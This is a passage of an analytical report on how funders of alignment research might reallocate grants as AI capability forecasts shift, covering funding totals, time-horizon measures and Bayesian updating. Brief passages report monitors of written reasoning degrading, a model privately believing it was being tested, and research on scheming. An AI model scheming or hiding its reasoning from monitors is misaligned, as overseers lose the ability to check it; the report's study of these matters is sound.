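# How funders of alignment research should revise their priorities when AI capability forecasts change

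## What alignment funders decide and what capability forecasts measure

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Some of it is engineering, such as building software that monitors an AI agent and halts it before it does damage. Some is closer to mathematics, such as looking for conditions that would justify trusting a system whose inner workings nobody designed by hand. Interpretability research examines trained networks to learn how they reach their outputs. AI companies employ many alignment researchers, and philanthropic foundations provide most of the funding outside those companies.

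A foundation that signs a grant for alignment research this year hopes to see a result in two or four years. The value of that result will depend a good deal on how capable AI systems are by then. Funders therefore read forecasts of AI capability, but the forecasts keep changing. In early 2026, some of the best-known ones moved by about eighteen months within a quarter.

### Who pays, and how much

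Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

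At least three figures are available for Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety funding, and they differ mostly because they cover different things. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety, up from $46 million in 2024. The $351 million figure also includes security and fieldbuilding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, reports $409 million, the sum of the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly ($85 million). Those lists omit some grants. The $157 million figure is the best starting point for alignment research in the strict sense, though it probably includes some work outside that definition.

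Manifund's figures for the main funders, as of November 2026, are these:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What to know about the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 2025 covers two funds, as above |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | An estimate; the foundation has published no list of its AI grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Mostly grants it recommends to private donors; 2026 is a target it has since taken off its website |
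| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 2026 is a ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | Pooled donors; focus on Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 2026 is the main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | First round of a new pooled process |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Academic research; 2026 is an estimate |

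With four smaller funders included, the rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums are uncertain, because funders give to one another, so some money is counted twice, and because commitments may not have been paid yet. Manifund cites a report that by late September the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. Even if the true totals are much lower, the field's budget has grown very fast, and one organisation supplies about half of it. Several of the other rows depend on the same few donors. Moskovitz is funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and Jaan Tallinn is funding the other $34 million. Tallinn has also pledged $10 million to Lightcone Commons. A large part of the field's budget may therefore move when a handful of people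 change their minds about AI timelines.

Government money is small by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers, and two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offer university teams awards of about $1.5 million for one year. In late 2023, the AI companies also set up a joint fund for outside safety research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts it at over $10 million, and Manifund thinks the fund is now winding down. These figures exclude what the companies spend on their own safety staff. That spending matters to a foundation because a company may be about to build what an applicant proposes.

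### What a funder can change

A funder controls how much it spends, when it spends it, which research it pays for, and on what terms.

The amount a funder gives can change quickly. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team more than tripled its giving in one year, after concluding in early 2025 that shortages of money and people were holding the field back more than a shortage of useful research ideas. The timing of grants depends partly on the funder's choice and partly on its staffing. A grantmaker has to read the proposal, question the applicant and often reshape the plan. Coefficient staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. With enough staff, a funder can approve grants quickly. Coefficient took twelve days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million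 for an institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

Recent grants cover a wide range of research. Coefficient gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to do rigorous alignment research. It gave more than $70 million to Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control, which develops methods to keep an AI system from doing harm even if its aims are bad. It also supports programmes that train researchers.

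Grant terms deserve more attention than they get, because they determine how easily a funder can revisit its other decisions. Redwood's funding runs for two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has $68 million over three years. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, received $25.6 million in 2025 as three years of general support, which it can spend as it chooses. Tallinn's $10 million for Lightcone Commons depends on other funders contributing the same amount. A funder that has committed to three years of general support can still change its mind in month four, but it has given up most of its ability to act on that change.

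### What a capability forecast is

A capability forecast estimates the probability that AI systems will be able to do a specified thing by a given date. Many of the forecasts that funders read rely on a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the system takes. A 50% time horizon of five hours means that the system should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours. The evaluation organisation METR keeps a running record of time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with figures for 50% and 80% success on more than a hundred software tasks.

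The measure became popular because it combined many test scores into one line on a chart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model and found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the time horizon that the best AI model would have at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of less than 15 hours and a one in five chance of more than 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Seven weeks later she called her software forecasts much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours with most of the year left. She also warned against taking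 the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66. Few of the test tasks are that long, and for many of the long ones METR had guessed the human time rather than measured it.

Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond that range. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Measurement has also become harder as models have improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the capabilities relevant to AI research as harder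 to measure than before.

A funder ultimately cares about arrival rather than time horizons. Arrival is the point at which AI is powerful enough that alignment work finished later either comes too late or is done mostly by AI. The second outcome is much better than the first, but both have the same consequence for a grant that hasn't yet produced anything. A person's timelines are their probability distribution over the date of arrival.

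Forecasters usually date milestones that they can define more sharply than arrival in this sense, so the funder has to choose one as a stand-in. The forecasting group AI Futures Project uses several. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the "Automated Coder" as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places a stronger milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. The second is probably the better stand-in, since a company that can automate AI research in general can presumably automate much alignment research, but the first has the longer published record.

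*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) clarified that these dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Governments or companies might deliberately slow it down, so a funder's own timelines should be somewhat later, depending on how likely the funder thinks a slowdown is.

### Why one date is not enough

People tend to reduce a forecast to a single year, which can hide the difference between its most likely year and its median. Many readers took the title of the scenario *AI 2027* as the date by which its writers expected superhuman AI. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication, but their medians were later. If the probability peaks early and then declines over decades, the median comes after the peak.

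For a funder, the later part of the distribution can matter more than either date. In the August update, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which puts his median before 2030. (His model had returned 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.) On his figures, a four-year research programme running from January 2027 to January 2031 has a 20% to 40% chance of finishing before the Automated Coder appears. A funder might well pay for that chance of having the right theory when it is needed, even though the programme would finish at least a year after the median date. Two funders with the same median could reasonably disagree about this programme if only one of them thinks that not having the Automated Coder by 2030 would probably mean AI progress had hit a serious obstacle.

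### A three-year grant and a three-month revision

The AI Futures Project published forecasts on 31 December 2025 and updated them on 2 April 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Suppose a foundation had signed a three-year grant on 1 January 2026, the length of Epoch AI's. The work would end in December 2028. By Kokotajlo's median on the day of signing, the results would come about a year before the Automated Coder. By his median three months later, they would come about six months after it. The grantee had used up one-twelfth of its term and perhaps hired a few people. By Lifland's medians the same grant went from about three years of slack to about a year and a half, which is uncomfortable but no disaster. (In November the group moved again, and now expects the Superhuman AI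 Researcher in 2027.)

It isn't obvious that the foundation should have done anything in April. The next revision might have gone the other way. The foundation may have already owed the money under contract, and researchers who have left other jobs for a project can't simply be dismissed and rehired later. Some results also keep part of their value when they come late. But a foundation that never acts on revisions has little reason to read forecasts.

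### An example fund

To illustrate these choices, we will use an invented fund with $100 million to spend on alignment research. Four projects have applied, and together they could use more than that.

- Project A builds monitoring tools for AI agents. It has a short lead time, meaning the time from a grant to a result that someone can use: the tools will be usable within a year.
- Project B is a theory programme that needs four years. If it starts in January 2027, it is the programme in the calculation above.
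- Project C trains new researchers. Its lead time is harder to state, because the training comes first and the trainees' own research comes after. Such programmes can also take years to reach any size. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers; the first cohort had 5 fellows, and cohorts now have around 100.
- Project D writes safety software that the frontier companies might build anyway. What matters most here is default provision, the chance that companies, other funders or AI systems will supply a result without this grant. If that chance is 80%, four-fifths of the time the fund will have bought something the world was about to get for nothing, except perhaps a little sooner.

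## Judging whether a forecast has really changed

Before the example fund moves money between its four projects, it has to find out why a forecast changed. A forecast date can move because of new evidence about AI systems, a correction to the forecaster's model, or a switch to a different milestone. New evidence is a reason for anyone to revise. A correction to a model matters mainly to people who had relied on that model, and a switch to a different milestone is no reason to revise.

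The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons along with its dates, so a funder can take its revisions apart.

### Four revisions in eleven months

| Revision | What moved | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The model's date for full coding automation, by three to five years later | A rebuilt model with different assumptions |
| April 2026 | Medians for the Automated Coder: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Mostly new evidence, plus a lower estimate of what the milestone requires |
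| August 2026 | Medians slightly earlier | Two new forecasting methods; the forecasts now explicitly assume the fastest feasible pace |
| November 2026 | The Superhuman AI Researcher: Kokotajlo had given an even chance before 2029, and now all the forecasters think 2027 likely | One outside report on Anthropic; the headline milestone also changed |

The December date came from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research in the years before it could do all the coding, which accounted for a large part of the delay. Nobody had measured that speed-up well, so the change was based more on judgement than on data.

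Several newspapers reported AI Futures Project's new model as an expert postponing his prediction. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, describes their mistakes. The Guardian, the Independent and others had compared the single most likely year in the old scenario with the new model's output. They had also taken that output for Kokotajlo's opinion, when the project's website was showing results from Lifland's settings. In a reply to readers, AI Futures Project said that one forecaster, apparently Kokotajlo, had shifted by less, "more like from 2027 to 2029".

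Lifland had never fully believed the earlier model. Its two versions gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, while his own median was 2030. By January 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was early 2032, about a year and a half later than the new model's estimate. His forecast had therefore shifted by roughly two years, while the model's had shifted by three to five. A funder who had relied on the model's date would have had to revise it by much more than one who had used Lifland's own median.

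Kokotajlo had already revised his forecast before the new model appeared. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought it possible that the best models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Kokotajlo talked to Greenblatt that August and moved his median for AI that matches top human experts to the end of 2029, from 2028 in the spring.

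The April revision rested on firmer evidence, though not all of it was new. AI Futures Project added three recently tested models and switched to METR's larger set of tasks, which showed a steeper trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because he found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. Lowering it by a factor of three removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months each, these account for a little over six months of the roughly eighteen-month shift in his forecast if growth is exponential, and probably less in his model, which lets growth accelerate. A funder who thought less of Opus 4.6 could leave out that part of the revision and accept the rest.

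The medians hardly moved in August, but their meaning changed. The project's supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had in practice assumed there would be none. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* settled on forecasts that assume no slowdown. The same date may therefore rest on different assumptions before and after August.

The November revision is the hardest to interpret because April's "mid-2028" was for an Automated Coder, while November's "2027" was for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The researcher is the harder milestone, so comparing the two dates understates how far the forecasters moved. Lifland and colleagues named a METR report on Anthropic as their biggest single source. They took it to imply that AI was progressing at 1.7 times the historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given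 an effect that large less than a 4% chance of occurring by November.

They then tried several methods on the new figures. Extrapolating from the speed-ups that AI company staff report gave mid-2028, and extrapolating from the degree to which Anthropic has automated its research tasks gave late 2027. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's figures, the median was February 2027. They published in a hurry, warned of possible errors, and could not determine why the August model had been wrong. The direction of this revision is much more trustworthy than any of the specific dates.

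### What the indicators miss

Time horizons are still the most familiar indicator. By spring 2026 METR's older tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of much longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Greenblatt had calculated a doubling time of about four and a half months for 2025 and six for 2024.

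METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more dependable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's completion times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which nobody outside METR can check yet.

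Even a dependable growth rate doesn't give a date, because forecasters disagree about how long a time horizon AI needs to reach. In the December model, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years, while Lifland's figure, as AI Futures Project confirmed to a reader, was about 125 years. Those figures are 5.4 doublings apart, or two and a half years of plain exponential growth at the 5.5 months per doubling that both then assumed. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are those of a skilled newcomer rather than someone who knows the project.

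The August update therefore gave most weight to coding speed-up, the factor by which AI makes software engineers at AI companies faster. The simple version of the method subtracts one from the speed-up and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(final speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a final speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1. That amount must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the final speed-up arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which he got from Anthropic's staff surveys after a correction, it arrives in November 2027. With the five-month doubling time and a present speed-up of 1.04, which he regards as something like a lower bound, it arrives in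 spring 2030.

This indicator at least has a meaningful end point, but nobody knows its present value. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of a factor of 4 in April 2026. A METR study found a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

Company revenue is easier to count. The August update relates it to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and finds that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of training models. Forecasting from revenue also requires a guess about how much a company would earn when it no longer needs its programmers. Kokotajlo was encouraged that time horizon, coding speed-up and revenue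 all gave him about the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker support than three separate measurements would be.

The share of research tasks that AI has automated is a newer indicator. Anthropic has published a graph of the percentage of its research and development tasks at various levels of automation, and Lifland and colleagues extrapolated it to get their late-2027 date. The graph describes a company's actual work, which METR's tasks do not, but the extrapolation leaves out the speedup that automation would bring. The share can also mislead about speed, because if agents did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast.

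A scenario with dated predictions can serve as another check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their own scenario and estimated that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later raised to 75%. The result depends on how the predictions are grouped, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start.

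### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The strongest evidence for the November revision is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewing employees and reading internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, and adding that to the earlier rate of 1 gives the 1.7 in the AI Futures forecast.

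A funder can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and told METR it did so to keep useful information from competitors. The published figures also depend on choices in the analysis, which moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers included, the acceleration was 1.4. METR suggested that this could be lower than 1.9 because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The arrival date depends on the pace of whichever company gets there first, so neither 1.4 nor 1.9 is obviously the right number to use.

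The 80% figure is the weakest part of the argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then changed position. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computing power as a large part of the explanation, but it had not ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth in experimental computing power would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

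Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that staff report. In informal polls, Anthropic's researchers reported speed-ups as high as 12. Tadepalli calculates that even a speed-up of 7 would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, which is hard to believe. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli converts those answers into a speed-up of only 1.3. The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI's survey leaves out the help that GPT-5.2 already gave. But GPT-5.2 dates from around the start of Anthropic's fast period, so the survey is still evidence of how much AI has added since then.

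Other tests in 2026 looked at individual parts of research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research on research taste, roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In these results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose results can be checked. Many sceptics had expected this skill to be difficult for AI.

The models did badly on the tasks in METR's November tests that were harder to score. They designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that OpenAI has admitted the same gap in its own data.

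These results are fairly consistent with each other. AI has become very good at research where it can score its progress as it goes, but it is much weaker at work where success is hard to define. The acceleration at Anthropic is probably real. How long it lasts will depend on how soon the work that AI is weaker at slows down everything else, which we can't tell from METR's report.

### How far to move

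Bayes' rule turns a judgement like this into revised probabilities. Suppose the example fund considers three cases: early, middle and late arrival. Early arrival leaves time only for quick projects such as A's monitoring tools, while late arrival leaves ample time even for B's four-year theory programme. At the start of November the fund assigns these cases probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%.

Then it reads METR's report. It asks how probable such a report would have been in each of the three cases, and decides that it would be four times as probable with early arrival as with late, and twice as probable with middle arrival as with late. Only these ratios matter. The fund multiplies each prior probability by its weight and divides by the total, which is 200:

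| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Weight of the evidence | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| After the report | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Early arrival has doubled in probability and late arrival has halved. The weights are a matter of opinion, but writing them down shows how much an objection would change the forecast. If Tadepalli persuades the fund that computing power explains much of the acceleration, and the fund cuts the weights to 2, 1.5 and 1, the probabilities of early, middle and late arrival become about 29%, 43% and 29%. The dispute over METR's report then changes the probability of early arrival by eleven percentage points, which is enough to change some grants but hardly the fund's whole strategy.

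Counting the same evidence twice is a bigger danger. A week after the report, the fund will see the AI Futures Project's new forecast, then commentary on the forecast, then a board member's alarmed email about the commentary. All three rest mainly on the same report. If the fund applied the weights of 4, 2 and 1 a second time, it would get about 62%, 31% and 8%. A new forecast from people the fund respects does add some evidence, because they may have seen or understood more than the fund has, but the fund should ask which observations in the forecast are new.

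By the same arithmetic, a sound forecaster can't expect to revise in a known direction. If they are sure that next quarter they will give early arrival a higher probability, they already have grounds to do so today. More exactly, the average of the possible revised probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the current probability.

Suppose the example fund had thought, before November, that a report of rapid acceleration had an 80% chance of appearing if arrival is early, 40% if middle and 20% if late. These figures have the same ratios of 4 to 2 to 1. Overall the chance of such a report was 40%:

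0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4

With the report, the probability of early arrival rises to 40%. Without it, by the same rule, early arrival would have fallen to about 7% and late arrival would have risen to 53%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average for early arrival is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 6.7%, or 20%, the same as before. So a fund that is ready to move money on alarming news should be just as ready to move some the other way when no such news comes, though few organisations meet to review their priorities when nothing has happened.

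In this example, the fund had a 60% chance of revising towards later arrival by 13 points and a 40% chance of revising towards earlier arrival by 20 points. Revisions in one direction can be more likely, as long as the average revision is zero. This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date, which tends to move later as time passes without the event happening. A funder that wants to know whether a forecaster is well calibrated should therefore track the probability of a fixed event, such as an Automated Coder arriving before January 2030.

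Real forecasters have made long runs of revisions in one direction. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts was 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, by April 2025, 2031. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in sixteen. He then moved his median later twice, to 2035, before moving it earlier again in 2026. Cotra had underestimated progress before she made her January forecast, which looked much too low by March. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks many people who revised after METR's report were making up for not revising earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. Tadepalli has the opposite complaint, that people revise readily on evidence for early arrival and much less on evidence against it.

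Both complaints can be right about different people. Half a dozen revisions are too few to distinguish a forecaster who updates too slowly from a good one working when progress happened to be fast. A funder also shouldn't assume that a median forecast that moved eighteen months earlier this spring will do so again next spring.

### Forecasters who still disagree

In July 2026, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gave a median forecast of 2038 for AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of science. He also treats that milestone as the deadline for alignment work, so it is unusually close to what this report means by arrival. His 80% interval ran from about three years away to more than a hundred. He gave this forecast before the November evidence and may have revised it since.

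Ord accepts that AI has improved very quickly on benchmarks, but he points out that each time models master one, people find another ability they lack, and that nobody knows how many more there will be. The largest recent gains came in mathematics and programming, where a system can try a problem thousands of times and check each answer, which most work doesn't allow. He also expects growth in computing power to slow, since companies can't keep raising their spending or taking over other industries' chips at the same rate. METR's results on designing evaluations support him. P-Zero Research's result counts somewhat against him, because he had named choosing experiments as an ability AI had yet to demonstrate, but it covers only tasks whose results can be checked.

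Ord and the AI Futures Project differ partly because they are forecasting different events. Mowshowitz lists six things that people may mean by timelines, including the development of a particular system, its effects in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. An AI that can replace AI researchers could exist well before an AI that can run a factory. Tadepalli notes that METR's report bears only on the automation of AI research and gives no reason to think the step from there to every other kind of expert work will be short. Much of the old disagreement between short and long timelines is about that step, and the November evidence does not change that part of the disagreement. People who accept the evidence still give different estimates. Mowshowitz, for example, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

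For a funder who respects both camps, it is better to average probabilities than dates. The midpoint between 2027 and 2038 is late 2032, and a plan built around that year would suit neither view. Ord's interval implies about a 10% chance of arrival within three years. If another forecaster gives 70% and the funder trusts both equally, the funder should use 40% and keep the long tail of later dates from Ord's forecast. Ord himself advises spreading work across early and late dates because he is uncertain about the timing. As results come in, the funder can shift its trust towards whoever gave a higher probability to what happened.

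### Deliberate slowdowns

Since the AI Futures dates assume the fastest feasible pace, a funder has to add its own allowance for a slowdown. Until 2026 most funders could set this close to zero. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would, among other things, make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

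A six-week delay at Anthropic does not push back the arrival of the forecast capabilities by six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not promised a similar delay. Funders should not change any grant because of a delay like this.

A compulsory wait could matter more. If arrival is still two or three model generations away, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation would add four to nine months, provided that the rule bound every leading developer and that companies couldn't use the time to speed up their next step. Nine months would be enough for Project A to finish its monitoring tools in time if they would otherwise have come slightly too late, but it would do little for Project B.

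No such law exists, so the funder should weigh it by its probability. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 if development went at the fastest feasible pace. A funder who accepts 50%, and thinks there is a one in four chance that a slowdown would delay such AI past that date, should plan on three quarters of 50%, or about 38%. This is better than adding a few months to every date, because a slowdown will probably either fail or last a long time. An international pause, for example, could last for years.

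Calls for a slowdown are also evidence about capability, since the people making them can see unreleased models. But Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, so a funder that has already revised its forecast in response to METR's report has probably accounted for most of what worries him. It should be wary of moving the forecast earlier again in response to his call.

The example fund's probabilities describe what it thinks will happen, and they already allow for some slowdown. It therefore leaves them at 40%, 40% and 20% after Anthropic's announcement. It would move them towards late arrival if the United States and China agreed on limits that inspectors could check.

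## Working out which research gains or loses value

When the example fund revises its forecast towards early arrival, Project B, the four-year theory programme, clearly loses value, and Project A's monitoring tools gain value. Whether Project B loses enough to justify changing a grant depends on what each project would be worth at each arrival date.

The expected value of a project is a sum over the possible arrival dates:

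value = sum over dates of [probability of the date × chance the result is ready in time × usefulness at that date × (1 − default provision)]

Usefulness means how much good the result would do per dollar if nobody else had it. The fund has to multiply the factors for each arrival date before adding the results across dates, because the factors change with the date. A four-year programme that starts now may be worth nothing if arrival comes in 2028 and a great deal if it comes in 2034. The fund can't learn its value in either case from its value at the midpoint, 2031.

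A new forecast mainly alters the probabilities. The other factors call for knowledge of the research itself.

### Lead time

Lead time ends when someone can use the result, which may be before or long after publication. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that people were using before the paper came out. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One turns a model's internal activity, which is long lists of numbers, into a description in ordinary language, and the other learns to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

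These researchers worked at the company that needed the tool. An outside group with the same idea might have spent months getting access to a suitable model and persuading a company to adopt the result, and a funder should count those months too.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on theory, has much further to go. Winer (2026) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC hopes to estimate from a network's weights how often it would behave catastrophically, without having to observe any such behaviour. One of its best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than running them on random inputs does. Neither the weights nor the inputs of real models are random. Winer lists four things that ARC still needs: estimators for a much wider range of systems, tools that detect structure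 as training adds it to a model, a way to handle real-world inputs, and a mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward.

A funder of such work has to judge the chance that all four pieces will be ready in time. If each had a 70% chance of being ready within four years, independently of the others, the chance of having all four would be 24%. The pieces probably aren't independent, since Winer describes progress on one problem leading to progress on others, so the chance of having all four could be much higher.

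Better AI also shortens the time research takes to produce results. Researchers can check an estimate of a neural network's average output against the actual average, and AI has improved fastest at work with checkable answers. A funder who expects advanced AI sooner should therefore also expect some theoretical work to finish sooner, though perhaps not by enough to make up for the lost time.

### Shelf life

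Many monitoring tools read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They are cheap, and they work as long as the model writes down what it is thinking. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. There are already signs of this. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

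A monitor that depends on a model's written reasoning may work for only a few model generations. That could be long enough if the forecast capabilities arrive early, but if they arrive late, the fund may have to pay for a replacement.

Concern that findings will soon be outdated can also push a research group towards slower work. Apollo Research used to concentrate on testing whether current models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue their own aims. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gave such tests lower priority than studying how scheming would arise in future systems, because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". The new work will presumably take longer to produce results, but a finding about how training leads to scheming could remain useful through several generations of models.

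### Default provision

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company already runs fixed sets of alignment tests, monitors models during training and deployment, and has auditors try to provoke misbehaviour. A foundation that paid for another general set of tests for OpenAI's models would probably be buying something close to what OpenAI has. If the foundation wanted an independent check on OpenAI's results, much less of that work would happen without its money, even if the outside group used exactly the same methods, because OpenAI can't check itself independently.

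Companies would often build the same tools eventually, so a grant may only make them available sooner. Suppose a company would build a monitor in 2029 and a grant could deliver the same monitor in 2028. The grant would add one year of use. That year is worth a lot if the forecast AI capability arrives during it, and not much if the capability arrives in 2035.

A funder can learn a good deal about which work would get done without its money by asking people at AI companies. They may not be free to discuss their company's plans, but they can sometimes say whether they would use a tool, and a company that badly wants a tool will often build it itself.

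### Scoring the four projects

The example fund first applies the formula to Project A, using invented figures:

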